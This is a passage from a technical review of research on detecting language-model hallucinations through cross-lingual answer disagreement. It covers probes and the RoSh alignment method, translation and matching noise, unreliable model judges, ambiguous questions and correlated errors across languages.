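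*PolyFact* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model retrieves "London" but does not produce the Spanish "Londres". Training the model to be consistent across languages reduced the problem. In other cases, the answer may never reach the last layers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained a model on data with no Persian text about certain subjects, so it could learn about them only from other languages. Little of what it learned in English carried over to Persian.

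Ahmad and colleagues estimated how much each kind of failure contributes when models judge whether claims are true. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and compared it with the model's own verdicts. The probe reached an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other seven languages, while the verdicts reached 0.870 and 0.823. Of the 0.046 gap between the verdicts' scores in English and the other languages, about 0.026 came from weaker information inside the model and 0.021 from the model failing to use information it had.

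Their correction, RoSh, targets the failure to use information. They suspected that models encode truth in every language but along different directions, while the output stage reads only the direction that works for English. RoSh shifts and rotates the activations to line them up with the English ones:

h′ = (h − μ) R + μ_en

Here h is the activation for a claim in another language, μ and μ_en are the average activations in that language and in English, and R is the rotation that best matches the activations for 750 claims available in both languages. RoSh applies this rotation and shift at up to three layers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They can't add information about whether a claim is true, so any improvement must come from information the model already had.

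On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap with English. For the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs of claims, performance fell well below that of the uncorrected models, so the gain depends on matching the right claims. RoSh helped a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters much less, raising its AUROC in Arabic from 0.642 to 0.658.

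RoSh could make a cross-lingual check more accurate by reducing false alarms from a weak comparison language. Models misjudged 15.7% of the claims in another language that they had judged correctly in English, and RoSh reduced this to 12.3%. But the method needs access to a model's activations, and the study tested only true-or-false verdicts. Choosing between "true" and "false" is easier than producing the name of a university, so the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

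### How often answers differ and which language is right

To measure how much a model's answers vary with the language of the question, Manev asked four open models about seven types of fact in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean, collecting ten answers per question at each of two randomness settings. Manev then compared the answers in each pair of languages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence that CausalAbstain uses. The distance is 1, its maximum, when two languages have no answers in common. If all ten answers in one language are the same and nine of the ten in another language match them, the distance is about 0.23.

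The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. The type of fact mattered more than the languages, with averages of 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religions and 0.41 for occupations. These figures measure differences, not errors, because many questions have several right answers. The chess player Boris Spassky, for example, held both French and Russian citizenship. Some of the distance also comes from random sampling.

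Manev then asked a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters to answer English questions from the perspective of a typical person in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria. In eight of nine comparisons, this moved its answers closer to those it gave in the corresponding language. Manev concludes that inconsistency arises at least partly because the model has several answers available and the language influences which one it gives. This kind of disagreement is not a sign that the model lacks the fact.

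True-or-false statements avoid the problem of several right answers. If a model calls a statement true in German and false in Korean, exactly one verdict is wrong, as long as both versions mean the same thing. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 true statements from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the statements in eight languages, and five models judged them.

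Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rejected 55.6% to 58.0% of the plausible false statements in German, but only 29.4% to 29.8% in Korean. So it must have correctly rejected at least a quarter of these statements in German but accepted them in Korean. Yet Llama accepted slightly more of the true statements in Korean than in German, so a test that used only true statements would have missed the problem.

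The table shows the likelihood ratio for a verdict of "false" when used as a warning. It covers false statements that have a plausible substitute for the subject and excludes "unsure" replies.

| Model and language | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 78% | 19% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 56% | 15% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 29% | 12% | 2.5 |
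| Qwen3-14B, English | 86% | 28% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, Korean | 94% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 87% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 85% | 33% | 2.6 |

Llama tends to label Korean statements true whether or not they are, while Qwen3 tends to label them false. Comparing either model's English and Korean verdicts would therefore flag many statements, even about facts the model has learned. Qwen3 labels more false statements correctly in Korean than in English, but its Korean "false" verdicts are nearly useless as warnings.

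Gemini's rejection rates varied much less between languages, but it may have an advantage in judging sentences it wrote itself. Park and colleagues counted an altered statement as false if Wikidata did not contain it. Wikidata is incomplete, so a few of the "false" statements could be true.

More recent models sometimes show the opposite pattern and do worse in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and translated them into English. It separated questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, from questions about local knowledge that is hard to find outside local sources, such as folk practices and regional food. The table gives accuracy in the original language, then in English.

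| Model | Same answer everywhere | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 67.0% / 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% / 72.1% | 57.0% / 51.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3% / 71.6% | 43.1% / 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% / 53.8% | 29.5% / 35.4% |

On questions about local knowledge, GPT-5.5 was 9.1 points more accurate in the original language than in English. It must therefore have been right only in the original language on at least 9.1% of these questions, and checking against its English answers would have flagged all of those correct answers. If it was ever right only in English, the two languages must have disagreed even more often.

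Translation may account for some of this difference. GPT-5.5 translated the questions, and its accuracy also fell by 2.7 points on questions whose answers don't depend on place. Subtracting those 2.7 points leaves 6.4 points attributable to local knowledge. The same calculation gives 6.3 points for Gemini and 5.2 for Claude. Even these figures could be too high, because the names of local dishes and customs are especially hard to translate.

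Most of the open models were more accurate in English on both kinds of question. A comparison language that works for Llama 3.1 may therefore be a poor choice for GPT-5.5. Most detection studies use small open models, so their results can't establish which language to use with a leading commercial model.

### Choosing comparison languages and responding to flags

A system can reduce the harm from access failures by choosing the comparison language to suit the topic. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *MLINGCONF* with questions about the culture, geography and society of Britain and the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand. In the language tied to the question, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters generally answered more accurately, and its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. On general questions, English usually gave the highest accuracy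 and the best-calibrated confidence.

Xue and colleagues then had the model identify the language most closely tied to each question, then answer the question in that language. Accuracy was 79.46%, compared with 77.68% for the best single language. The difference is about 15 questions out of 857, so it could be due to chance. AUROC was also only slightly higher, at 0.773 compared with 0.769 for the best single language.

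Diskind and colleagues found a larger benefit. Translating every question into English raised accuracy by 12 points on CLIKE and 9 on ECLeKTic. Accuracy rose by 16 and 15 points when the model first considered where the fact comes from and then chose a language. It rose by only 7 and 6 points when the model reasoned in the question's language, so the choice of language seems to help beyond the extra reasoning. On ECLeKTic, letting the model choose worked slightly better than telling it which language had the Wikipedia article.

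Some of these gains may come from handling names better. In one example, a Japanese question asked which company built the Preconsa district. When the model translated the question into English, it turned the name into "Prikon" and found no such place. When it worked in Spanish, it restored the name and answered that a company called PRECONSA had built the district. The English attempt failed because of the mangled name, so it didn't test the model's memory of the fact.

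A detector's best comparison language also depends on the user's language. If an Italian user asks about Stiglitz, Spanish is a good choice because the model is more likely to know the answer in that language. If a Spanish speaker asks, the answer already comes from the language in which the model is most likely to know it, and a check in English could easily do more harm than good. Repeating the question in Spanish would avoid that risk.

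Another option is to weight each language by its measured accuracy. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, argue for something similar after testing models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. They want models to recognise how reliable they are in each language and to draw on the most trustworthy one. If there are K possible answers, all wrong answers are equally likely and errors in different languages are independent, the best weight for a language with accuracy a is

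w = ln((K − 1) a / (1 − a))

Suppose there are five plausible universities for Stiglitz, and that the model is 80% accurate on Argentine facts in Spanish and 40% accurate in English, French and German. Spanish gets a weight of 2.77 and each of the others 0.98. If the model answers La Plata in Spanish and Buenos Aires in the other three languages, La Plata loses by 2.77 to 2.94. The formula treats the three Buenos Aires answers as independent, although the model may have defaulted to the same famous university in all three languages. If those answers shared a single weight of 0.98, La Plata would win easily.

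The accuracy figures must also match the topic and the model. Overall accuracy would usually favour English, which is the wrong choice for GPT-5.5 on local knowledge. Measuring accuracy separately for each topic, language and model requires many questions with known answers, which are hardest to find for the languages where models are weakest.

A system can also treat disagreement between languages as a reason to search for evidence, instead of choosing one language's answer. In the Stiglitz example, a search could confirm the answer given to a Spanish speaker or correct the one given to an English speaker. A false alarm would then usually lead to only one unnecessary search, whereas a system that abstains would withhold a right answer.

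The results on ECLeKTic suggest how much a search could add. With the fixed set of languages, the majority vote was right on 53.4% of questions, and at least one language was right on 79.3%. So on about 26% of questions, at least one language had the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one, which means the languages must have disagreed. A rule that searched after any disagreement would cover all of these questions. It would also search on many that the vote had answered correctly, and it would miss any on which every language gave the same wrong answer.

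## Disagreement caused by translation, answer matching and open questions

When a model's answers conflict because it can recall a fact in only some languages, at least one of them is wrong. But answers can also appear to conflict when the model has made no factual error. Translation may have changed the question, the model may have replied in the wrong language, or the matching step may have counted one name written in two scripts as two different answers. Some questions have several right answers, or a right answer that varies by country.

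### How noise weakens a flag

Suppose that a model's answers in two languages truly differ for 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8. Now suppose that faulty translation or matching makes 20% of all comparisons come out as disagreement, whatever the model answered. The check then flags 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84% of wrong answers and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of right ones, so the ratio falls to 3. In general,

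likelihood ratio = (n + (1 − n)d_w) / (n + (1 − n)d_r)

where n is the share of comparisons that disagree regardless, and d_w and d_r are the rates of true disagreement for wrong and right answers. The last column of the table assumes that 300 of every 1,000 answers are wrong.

| Noise (n) | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
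|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 77% |
| 5% | 81% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 71% |
| 10% | 82% | 19% | 4.3 | 65% |
| 20% | 84% | 28% | 3.0 | 56% |
| 40% | 88% | 46% | 1.9 | 45% |

The first few percentage points of noise weaken the signal most, because right answers would otherwise seldom disagree. Noise also slightly increases the share of errors caught, as a weak comparison language does, so recall alone would be misleading. At 20% noise, even an otherwise perfect check would have a ratio of only 5, because it would flag every wrong answer but also one right answer in five.

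Treating two different answers as the same harms the ratio less. If the matching step misses a fifth of true disagreements, the check flags 64% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. It catches fewer errors, but the ratio is still 8 as long as the step misses differences equally often for right and wrong answers.

### Faulty questions and replies in the wrong language

In their study of verifier languages, described earlier, Yeom and colleagues also checked 144 question-language pairs from each of three benchmarks for defects. In MMMLU, a professionally translated version of the MMLU exam, 38 of the 144 had major defects. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals, and some fractions had turned into dates. Two of the defective items were in English and had doubtful answer keys. The other 36 were among the 120 items in other languages, a defect rate of 30%. In Chinese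 and Hindi, the reviewers found up to 10 defective items out of 24.

A model that would otherwise answer correctly can easily choose a different letter when an option is corrupted. Not every defect changes the model's choice, so the resulting noise should be lower than 30%, but it could still be substantial. The questions for MKA, the abstention system, came from the same multilingual release, so similar defects may have affected its results.

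The other two benchmarks had one major defect each. Claude Opus 4.7 translated their questions, and the researchers corrected the translations before the audit. These counts don't prove that the model translates better than professionals, because the same team corrected the translations and then audited them. Only one person reviewed each item, so it's unknown how often two reviewers would agree on what counts as a major defect.

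MKA also depends on machine translation, which Duwal blames for MKA doing worse in Yoruba. Duwal cites the translation system's spBLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scores 26.6 from Yoruba into English and 13.8 from English into Yoruba, compared with 48.1 and 37.9 for Swahili, where MKA helped. The explanation is plausible, especially because MKA translates its answers from English back into Yoruba, the direction with the lower score. But two languages are little evidence, and MKA also did worse in Japanese, for which Duwal gives no translation scores.

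*Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2024) found a broader link between translation and consistency. The study had two models with 7 billion parameters, Bloomz and Baichuan2, translate between 12 languages in all 132 directions and answer factual questions in each language. Translation and consistency were both better among Germanic and Romance languages than in pairs involving other languages.

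Xing and colleagues suggest that improving translation could make models more consistent. However, the models did not translate the factual questions in this test, so the link between translation and consistency scores does not show that translation errors caused the inconsistent answers. Both scores could depend on how much text in each language a model was trained on. Related languages also spell many names alike, which could raise both scores.

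A model can reply in the wrong language even when the question is well translated. Yeom and colleagues reviewed 972 responses and found that 61.4% were in the language the prompt requested. Another 15.4% were in a different language, 9.5% mixed languages, 12.7% had no identifiable language (for example, a single option letter) and 1.0% were empty or refusals. Models followed requests for English least often, at 34.0%.

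These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary cross-lingual check, because five sixths of the sampled prompts requested an answer in a different language from the question. A check would normally ask a Hindi question and expect a Hindi answer. Still, an English reply to a Hindi question is weak evidence of what the model can state in Hindi, and may be harder for automated judges to grade. The judge in this study agreed with human reviewers on 81.5% of responses in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of mixed-language ones.

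### Ways to match answers

Exact match is the strictest method and works well when the possible answers are fixed. On MMMLU, comparing the option letter with the answer key agreed with reviewers' judgement of the chosen option 98.1% of the time. Exact match fails on free text whenever two correct answers use different words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but would score zero even on word overlap, a more lenient measure. Lists of accepted answers help, but they are often incomplete. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the list.

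Researchers can avoid some of these mismatches by restricting the form of the answer. Sun and colleagues asked for a final "Yes" or "No" in English for all seven of their languages, and stated the required unit in science problems so that an answer in metres would not conflict with one in feet. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models are asked for a short English answer whatever the language of the question.

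Requiring answers in English makes them easier to match but changes what the check tests. Yeom and colleagues asked trivia questions in other languages and found that accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher when they requested an English answer. The model no longer had to produce the name in the question's language, a step at which some access failures occur. A check that accepts only English answers would therefore raise fewer false alarms from access failures, but it could miss errors that a user would see when the model answers normally in Hindi.

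Comparing embeddings can match synonyms, but it gives a degree of similarity, so someone has to choose a cutoff for agreement. Xing and colleagues measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between embeddings of a model's answers across all pairs of the 12 languages. GPT-3.5 scored 0.706. The correct reference answers scored only 0.849, although the answers to each question meant the same thing in every language. So even if GPT-3.5 had given the reference answer every time, about half of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 would have remained.

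The choice of embedding model can also affect the result. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore uses two embedding models and treats similarity as a measure of closeness, separate from correctness. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares human and model answers about driving scenes, points out that a low similarity score can mean either that two answers make opposite claims or that they address different questions. To separate these cases, it has a language model first decide whether the answers are about the same thing, and only then whether they agree.

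An entailment model can compare answers using the two-way test from semantic entropy, which groups two answers only if each implies the other. This works poorly when one answer is more specific. "Catholicism" implies "Christianity" but not the reverse, so the test separates them even if both correctly answer a question about someone's religion. Accepting implication in one direction would fix this case, but it would also accept answers too vague to be useful. Short answers are also a problem because entailment models are trained on complete sentences, as Ilia and Aziz (2024) point out in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*. If the model was trained only on English, answers in other languages would also have to be translated first.

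A language model used as a judge can match answers that differ in wording, script or level of detail. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) instructs its judge to decide whether two answers refer to the same entity or value, and whether they are translations or transliterations of each other. The prompt also tells the judge to reject an answer if there is any ambiguity. This rule is sensible for grading, but a detector that used it would count every unclear comparison as a disagreement.

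Yeom and colleagues show how badly a judge model can distort a comparison between languages. Their judge, M-Prometheus-14B, is an open model trained for multilingual grading. It marked 66.0% of the reviewed MMMLU responses as correct, while human reviewers marked 37.9% as correct. It accepted 55 responses that had chosen a wrong option, and gave the top score of 5 to one of them, Aya Expanse 8B's answer to the biology question mentioned earlier.

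Over the full set of MMMLU responses, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions was 0.198 under exact match but would have been 0.038 under the judge's labels. A researcher who relied on the judge would have concluded that the models did almost equally well in both languages. The exact-match gap does not measure only the models' ability, however, because exact match counts an answer as wrong even when a corrupted Hindi option caused the error.

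On the two free-text benchmarks, the same judge was too strict, marking 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points fewer answers as correct than the reviewers did. On one of them, the gap was zero for answers requested in English or Korean but 14.0 points for Hindi, although each figure is based on only about 50 responses. If a detector used such a judge to compare answers, Hindi answers would appear to disagree more often than Korean ones, even if the model knew the same facts in both languages.

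Other studies also find judges unreliable across languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) had a model judge the same content in several languages and measured its consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across six datasets. Taking a vote across languages raised accuracy by about one percentage point on four of the datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.

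Few researchers check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists several studies that used model judges in more than one language without reporting the judges' reliability in each. In one study that did test a judge's self-consistency, only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept the same rank in all five repetitions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses the majority verdict of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which should reduce errors peculiar to one judge but not errors all three share.

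Translating all answers into English before comparing them lets researchers use English matching tools. Gupta and colleagues compare long answers this way and call the approach "Translate then Evaluate". For short answers, Manev similarly converts each answer into a standard English form, then counts how often each form occurs.

When answers are translated before they are compared, translation errors look like differences between the answers, as the round-trip test showed. That test may exaggerate the noise in an actual comparison, because it involves two translations, while comparing a Japanese answer with an English one needs only one. A translator can also hide a real disagreement, for example by replacing an unfamiliar wrong name with a familiar right one.

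Restricting the format and using exact match is usually the safest choice for short factual answers. Longer answers need a model judge that has been tested against human judgement in every language involved.

### Questions with several right answers

Better answer matching can't help when two different answers are both right. Ilia and Aziz give the example "What is a date?", which could be asking about a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. A model that gave all three answers would have high semantic entropy, even though none of them is wrong.

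They propose judging each answer separately. Their measure, PROBAR, is the share of sampled answers that fit any reasonable reading of the question:

PROBAR = adequate answers / all sampled answers

If eight of ten answers are adequate, PROBAR is 0.8, however much the eight differ. If all ten are the same nonsense, PROBAR is zero, even though their low semantic entropy would suggest confidence.

Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR in English on OPT models, now very old, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. For 50 ambiguous questions about a passage, they manually grouped the sampled answers by meaning. PROBAR still predicted errors better than semantic entropy, so faulty grouping was not the only reason semantic entropy did worse. However, they used a newer model, Mistral-Nemo, to classify answers as adequate or inadequate, so some of PROBAR's advantage could come from using a stronger model to check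 a weaker one. On ambiguous questions without a passage, PROBAR did best for three of the four model sizes.

A cross-lingual detector could borrow this idea by checking whether both answers could be right, instead of whether they mean the same thing. This can be easier than judging whether each answer is correct. For example, a judge that doesn't know the capital of Irion County can still tell that two answers naming different towns can't both be right.

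The language of a question sometimes changes which answer people expect. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen give the example of a model that answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Both answers are reasonable if the model knows nothing about the user. If the system prompt describes the user as British, Resck and colleagues count the change to Cervantes as a failure to follow instructions, but not as a false statement about literature.

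They measured such differences with 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. Their agreement score is a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every invalid reply as a disagreement. Without special training or a stated nationality, Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.309, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.409 and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.581. An analysis of the models' layers suggests that answers differ partly because those typical of a country associated with the prompt's language become more common in the later layers. A detector that treated every such difference as a sign of fabrication would raise many false alarms.

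Other questions have a definite answer that depends on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" or "When does the tax year end?" In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions in 12 languages, without naming a country. The language of a question often doesn't identify the country, since French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries.

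If a model gave the American answer in English and the Indonesian answer in Indonesian, a detector would flag two correct answers. But Mor-Lan and colleagues found that in languages other than English, the models' responses included the American answer 50% of the time on average, although it would have been correct for only 26% of the combinations of question and country. The models often gave it alongside the local answer, but in 6.5% of responses they gave it instead of the local answer. A model that named George Washington as the first president in both English and Indonesian would pass a cross-lingual check while giving the Indonesian user a wrong answer. Stating the country in both versions of the question makes the two answers comparable.

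Answers can also disagree because a fact has changed over time. Xing and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 named Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team in English and Spanish, but Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese. They treat Paris Saint-Germain as correct, although Messi had moved to Inter Miami in 2023, the year before their paper appeared. The disagreement is useful if the user wants to know his current team, because it shows that the model has outdated information. But it is not a sign that the model invented a club, since Messi had played for both.

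Some questions have no agreed answer. In *Same question, different history* (2026), models answered questions about disputed credit, such as who deserves recognition for a discovery. They named less prominent claimants more often when answering in the language associated with that claimant, but named dominant English-language claimants nearly every time in every language. Longer answers don't explain the difference, since answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average. Disagreement between languages may show in these cases that the English answer has left someone out, which a user might well want to know.

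Some models show such differences far more often than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. These answers are opinions and can't be right or wrong, so the differences are not hallucinations, and a detector should leave out such questions.

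### Controls for translation and matching errors

The most direct control is to have people check the translations. For *Location Not Found*, bilingual annotators translated the questions and supplied the local answers. A second annotator checked every translation and answer, and the researchers resolved the remaining discrepancies. The defects in MMMLU suggest that even professional translations need careful checking. Human review is practical for a benchmark of 44 questions, but not for a system that has to answer a new question within seconds.

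A live system could use a back-translation filter instead. It would translate each question into the comparison language and back, and skip the comparison if the meaning had changed. This would probably have caught the Japanese question in which "Preconsa" became "Prikon" in English. But it can miss an ambiguous translation, because the translator may restore the original word on the way back even though the model reads the translated word in a different sense. The filter is also likely to reject questions with rare names most often. Models often fabricate answers to these questions, so a detector's score on the remaining ones could overstate its performance.

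Repeated translation can help locate the cause of a disagreement. The system translates an English question into Hindi several times, preferably with different translators, and asks the model each version. If the Hindi answers conflict with one another, the wording may be the cause, although the model may also be guessing. If they agree with one another but differ from the English answer, a single translation error is a less likely explanation. Different translators can still make the same mistake, and every extra version requires another model call.

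Researchers need to test the matching step separately. They can pair correct answers to the same question in two languages and measure the share of pairs that the matching method marks as different. This share estimates how much matching contributes to the noise n in the formula above. Xing and colleagues' score of 0.849 for correct answers comes from a test of this kind, but it is an average similarity, not an error rate. Real replies are usually longer and messier than reference answers, so this test will tend to underestimate the noise from matching.

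Finally, rewording a question within one language gives a baseline for how much answers vary when the language stays the same. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) used this control with open models and questions about mythology. It compared answers to five wordings in one language with one another, then compared answers to five wordings in the culture's own language with answers to five in English. A model's successes and failures matched more closely within a language than between languages, so changing the language had an effect beyond that of changing the wording.

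The same comparison would work for a detector. Suppose right answers appear to conflict 12% of the time after a question is reworded in English and 28% of the time after it is translated into Hindi. The extra 16 points come from access failures, translation errors or harder matching. Repeating the test with human-checked translations and hand-matched answers would show how many of those points come from the model's own differences between languages.

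## Whether another language adds independent evidence

Careful translation and answer matching remove false disagreement, but they don't make a model's errors differ between languages. A check in a second language catches an error only if the model gives a different answer in that language. It improves on asking again in the source language only if the model would have repeated the same wrong answer there.

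On the Polish licensing exams, GPT-4o usually chose the same wrong option in both languages, which counts against the premise that guesses differ between languages. But multiple-choice questions make such matches more likely, and the study didn't compare changing the language with repeating the question in the same language. Developers also have to consider whether to use the computation for something else, such as asking a second model.

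### Errors that survive repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that repeated questioning misses. They recorded a model's answer to a question with randomness turned off, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature is the setting that controls randomness). They call a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. They compared meanings with the two-way test from semantic entropy.

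The count depends on these settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 to compute semantic entropy, and some errors that look stable at 0.5 would probably vary at 1.0.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but repeating a question could expose a smaller share of them.

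To compare detectors, the researchers built two test sets, one where all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and one where they were all inconsistent. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
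| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's detection performance collapses on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have near-zero entropy, while some right answers vary, so the right answers often get higher hallucination scores. The drops for P(True) and the probe are more informative because neither method resamples. The model's activations seem to resemble those for right answers more closely when it makes a self-consistent error than when it makes other errors.

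The study drew all 16 answers to each question from one wording in one language, so it does not show whether these errors would persist in another language. Rewording a question sometimes removes an error, as with the model that misjudged whether 3691 is prime until SAC3 rephrased the question. No published study appears to have tested whether translation has the same effect.

Such a test would need to measure how often translation changes stable right answers as well as stable wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 stable answers, of which 100 are wrong, and translation changes 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The check would catch 40 errors that repetition had missed, but it would also flag 90 right answers, so only 31% of the flagged answers would be wrong. A flag could still justify searching for evidence about the answer, but a system that abstained on every flag would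 withhold more than two right answers for each error it caught.

### Questions answered wrongly in every language

*PolyFact* offers some indirect evidence. It tested two models with 7 billion parameters on 2,039 four-option multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. OLMo-2, which learned mainly from English text, was consistently right in all 12 languages on 1.7% of the questions and consistently wrong on 1.5%. For the more multilingual Qwen-2.5, the figures were 5.3% and 1.7%.

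Whether these figures are evidence of shared errors depends on what "consistently wrong" means. If it means that the model chose the same wrong option every time, chance can't explain the result, because a model that guessed evenly and independently would do this on about one in 5.6 million questions. If it only means that every answer was wrong, the same kind of guessing would produce it on 3.2% of questions (0.75¹² ≈ 0.032), so the observed 1.5% and 1.7% would not be evidence of shared errors.

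Under the stricter reading, OLMo-2 was often wrong even when all 12 answers agreed. It was right on 53% of those questions, compared with an average accuracy of about 44% over all questions. Unanimity was a better sign of a correct answer for Qwen-2.5, which was right on 76% of such questions, compared with an average of 51%. In both models, unanimity was so rare that a system requiring it would answer almost no questions.

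### Why languages share errors

Text in different languages often shares sources, through translation, news agencies and encyclopedias. A popular misconception can therefore appear in the training data in many languages, and a model can learn it from each. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions and biases from later training cause some self-consistent errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

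A model that lacks a fact may also choose the most prominent candidate whichever language it works in, such as the University of Buenos Aires in the Stiglitz example. Diskind and colleagues describe a similar case in which the model had to name the missing ingredient of *gloriao*, a traditional Portuguese drink. It answered lemon zest in English, but in Portuguese it mentioned both coffee and lemon peel before correctly choosing coffee. The wrong answer was plausible in both languages, so a slightly weaker memory of the recipe could have led to the same error in both.

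The structure of multilingual models gives another reason to expect shared errors. According to the research review in *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026), researchers generally agree with Wang and colleagues that languages largely share a model's middle layers, but disagree about whether the representation there is essentially English or belongs to no particular language.

If a model settles on a wrong answer in the shared layers, the last layers should express that answer in any language the user chooses. An error that arises in the last layers is more likely to stay in one language, as with LLaMA2's wrong answer in Chinese about the capital of Canada. If so, asking in another language would be better at exposing facts that a model fails to express than answers it has made up. Researchers haven't tested this prediction, but it conflicts with the usual reason for using disagreement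 to detect hallucinations.

### What correlated answers are worth

Shared errors limit how much evidence a larger number of languages can provide. If the errors in every pair of answers have a correlation of r, then n answers are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Here r is 0 if an error in one answer doesn't predict an error in another, and 1 if the answers are always right or wrong together. With 13 answers and r = 0.5, the result is 13/7, or about 1.9. No number of further answers could raise it above 1/r, which is 2. At r = 0.2, the same 13 answers would count as 3.8.

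The formula assumes the same error correlation for every pair of languages, but errors in Spanish and Portuguese are probably more correlated than errors in Spanish and Japanese. One well-chosen language could therefore provide nearly as much evidence as a dozen related ones. Repeated samples in one language also have correlated errors, so a second language is worth using if its errors are less correlated with the original answer's errors than another sample's would be.

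### Thirteen answers on an equal budget

Diskind and colleagues came closest to comparing repeated attempts in one language with attempts across several languages on equal terms. In one condition, the model reasoned through each question 13 times in the question's own language. In the other, it reasoned through the question once in each of a fixed set of languages (13 for CLIKE). The table gives the share of questions with a right final answer and the share with at least one right attempt. The final answers come from a majority vote on CLIKE and from the minority-aware method on ECLeKTic.

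| | Question's language, 13 times | Fixed set of languages |
|---|---|---|
| CLIKE, final answer right | 61.2% | 72.3% |
| CLIKE, at least one attempt right | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| ECLeKTic, final answer right | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| ECLeKTic, at least one attempt right | 71.6% | 79.3% |

On CLIKE, a single attempt in the question's language was right 62.1% of the time, and voting over 13 such attempts was no more accurate. Voting across languages was 11 points more accurate than voting within one language. Under another rule, which the paper calls "naive", the gap on CLIKE was 7 points (71.0% against 64.0%). Working in other languages can use more tokens because the model also has to translate, but the paper's cross-lingual methods were more accurate at every token count it plots.

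These results show that answers in different languages were far from independent, because thirteen independent attempts, each right 62% of the time, would almost always include a right one. The beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes, gives an r of about 0.8 for the repeated attempts on CLIKE, making them equivalent to 1.2 independent answers. If the attempts in other languages were also right about 62% of the time, their r was about 0.6, making them equivalent to 1.6. Much of this correlation arises simply because some facts are easy and others hard. Still, the estimate suggests that changing the language adds some independence, though much less than 13 languages would suggest.

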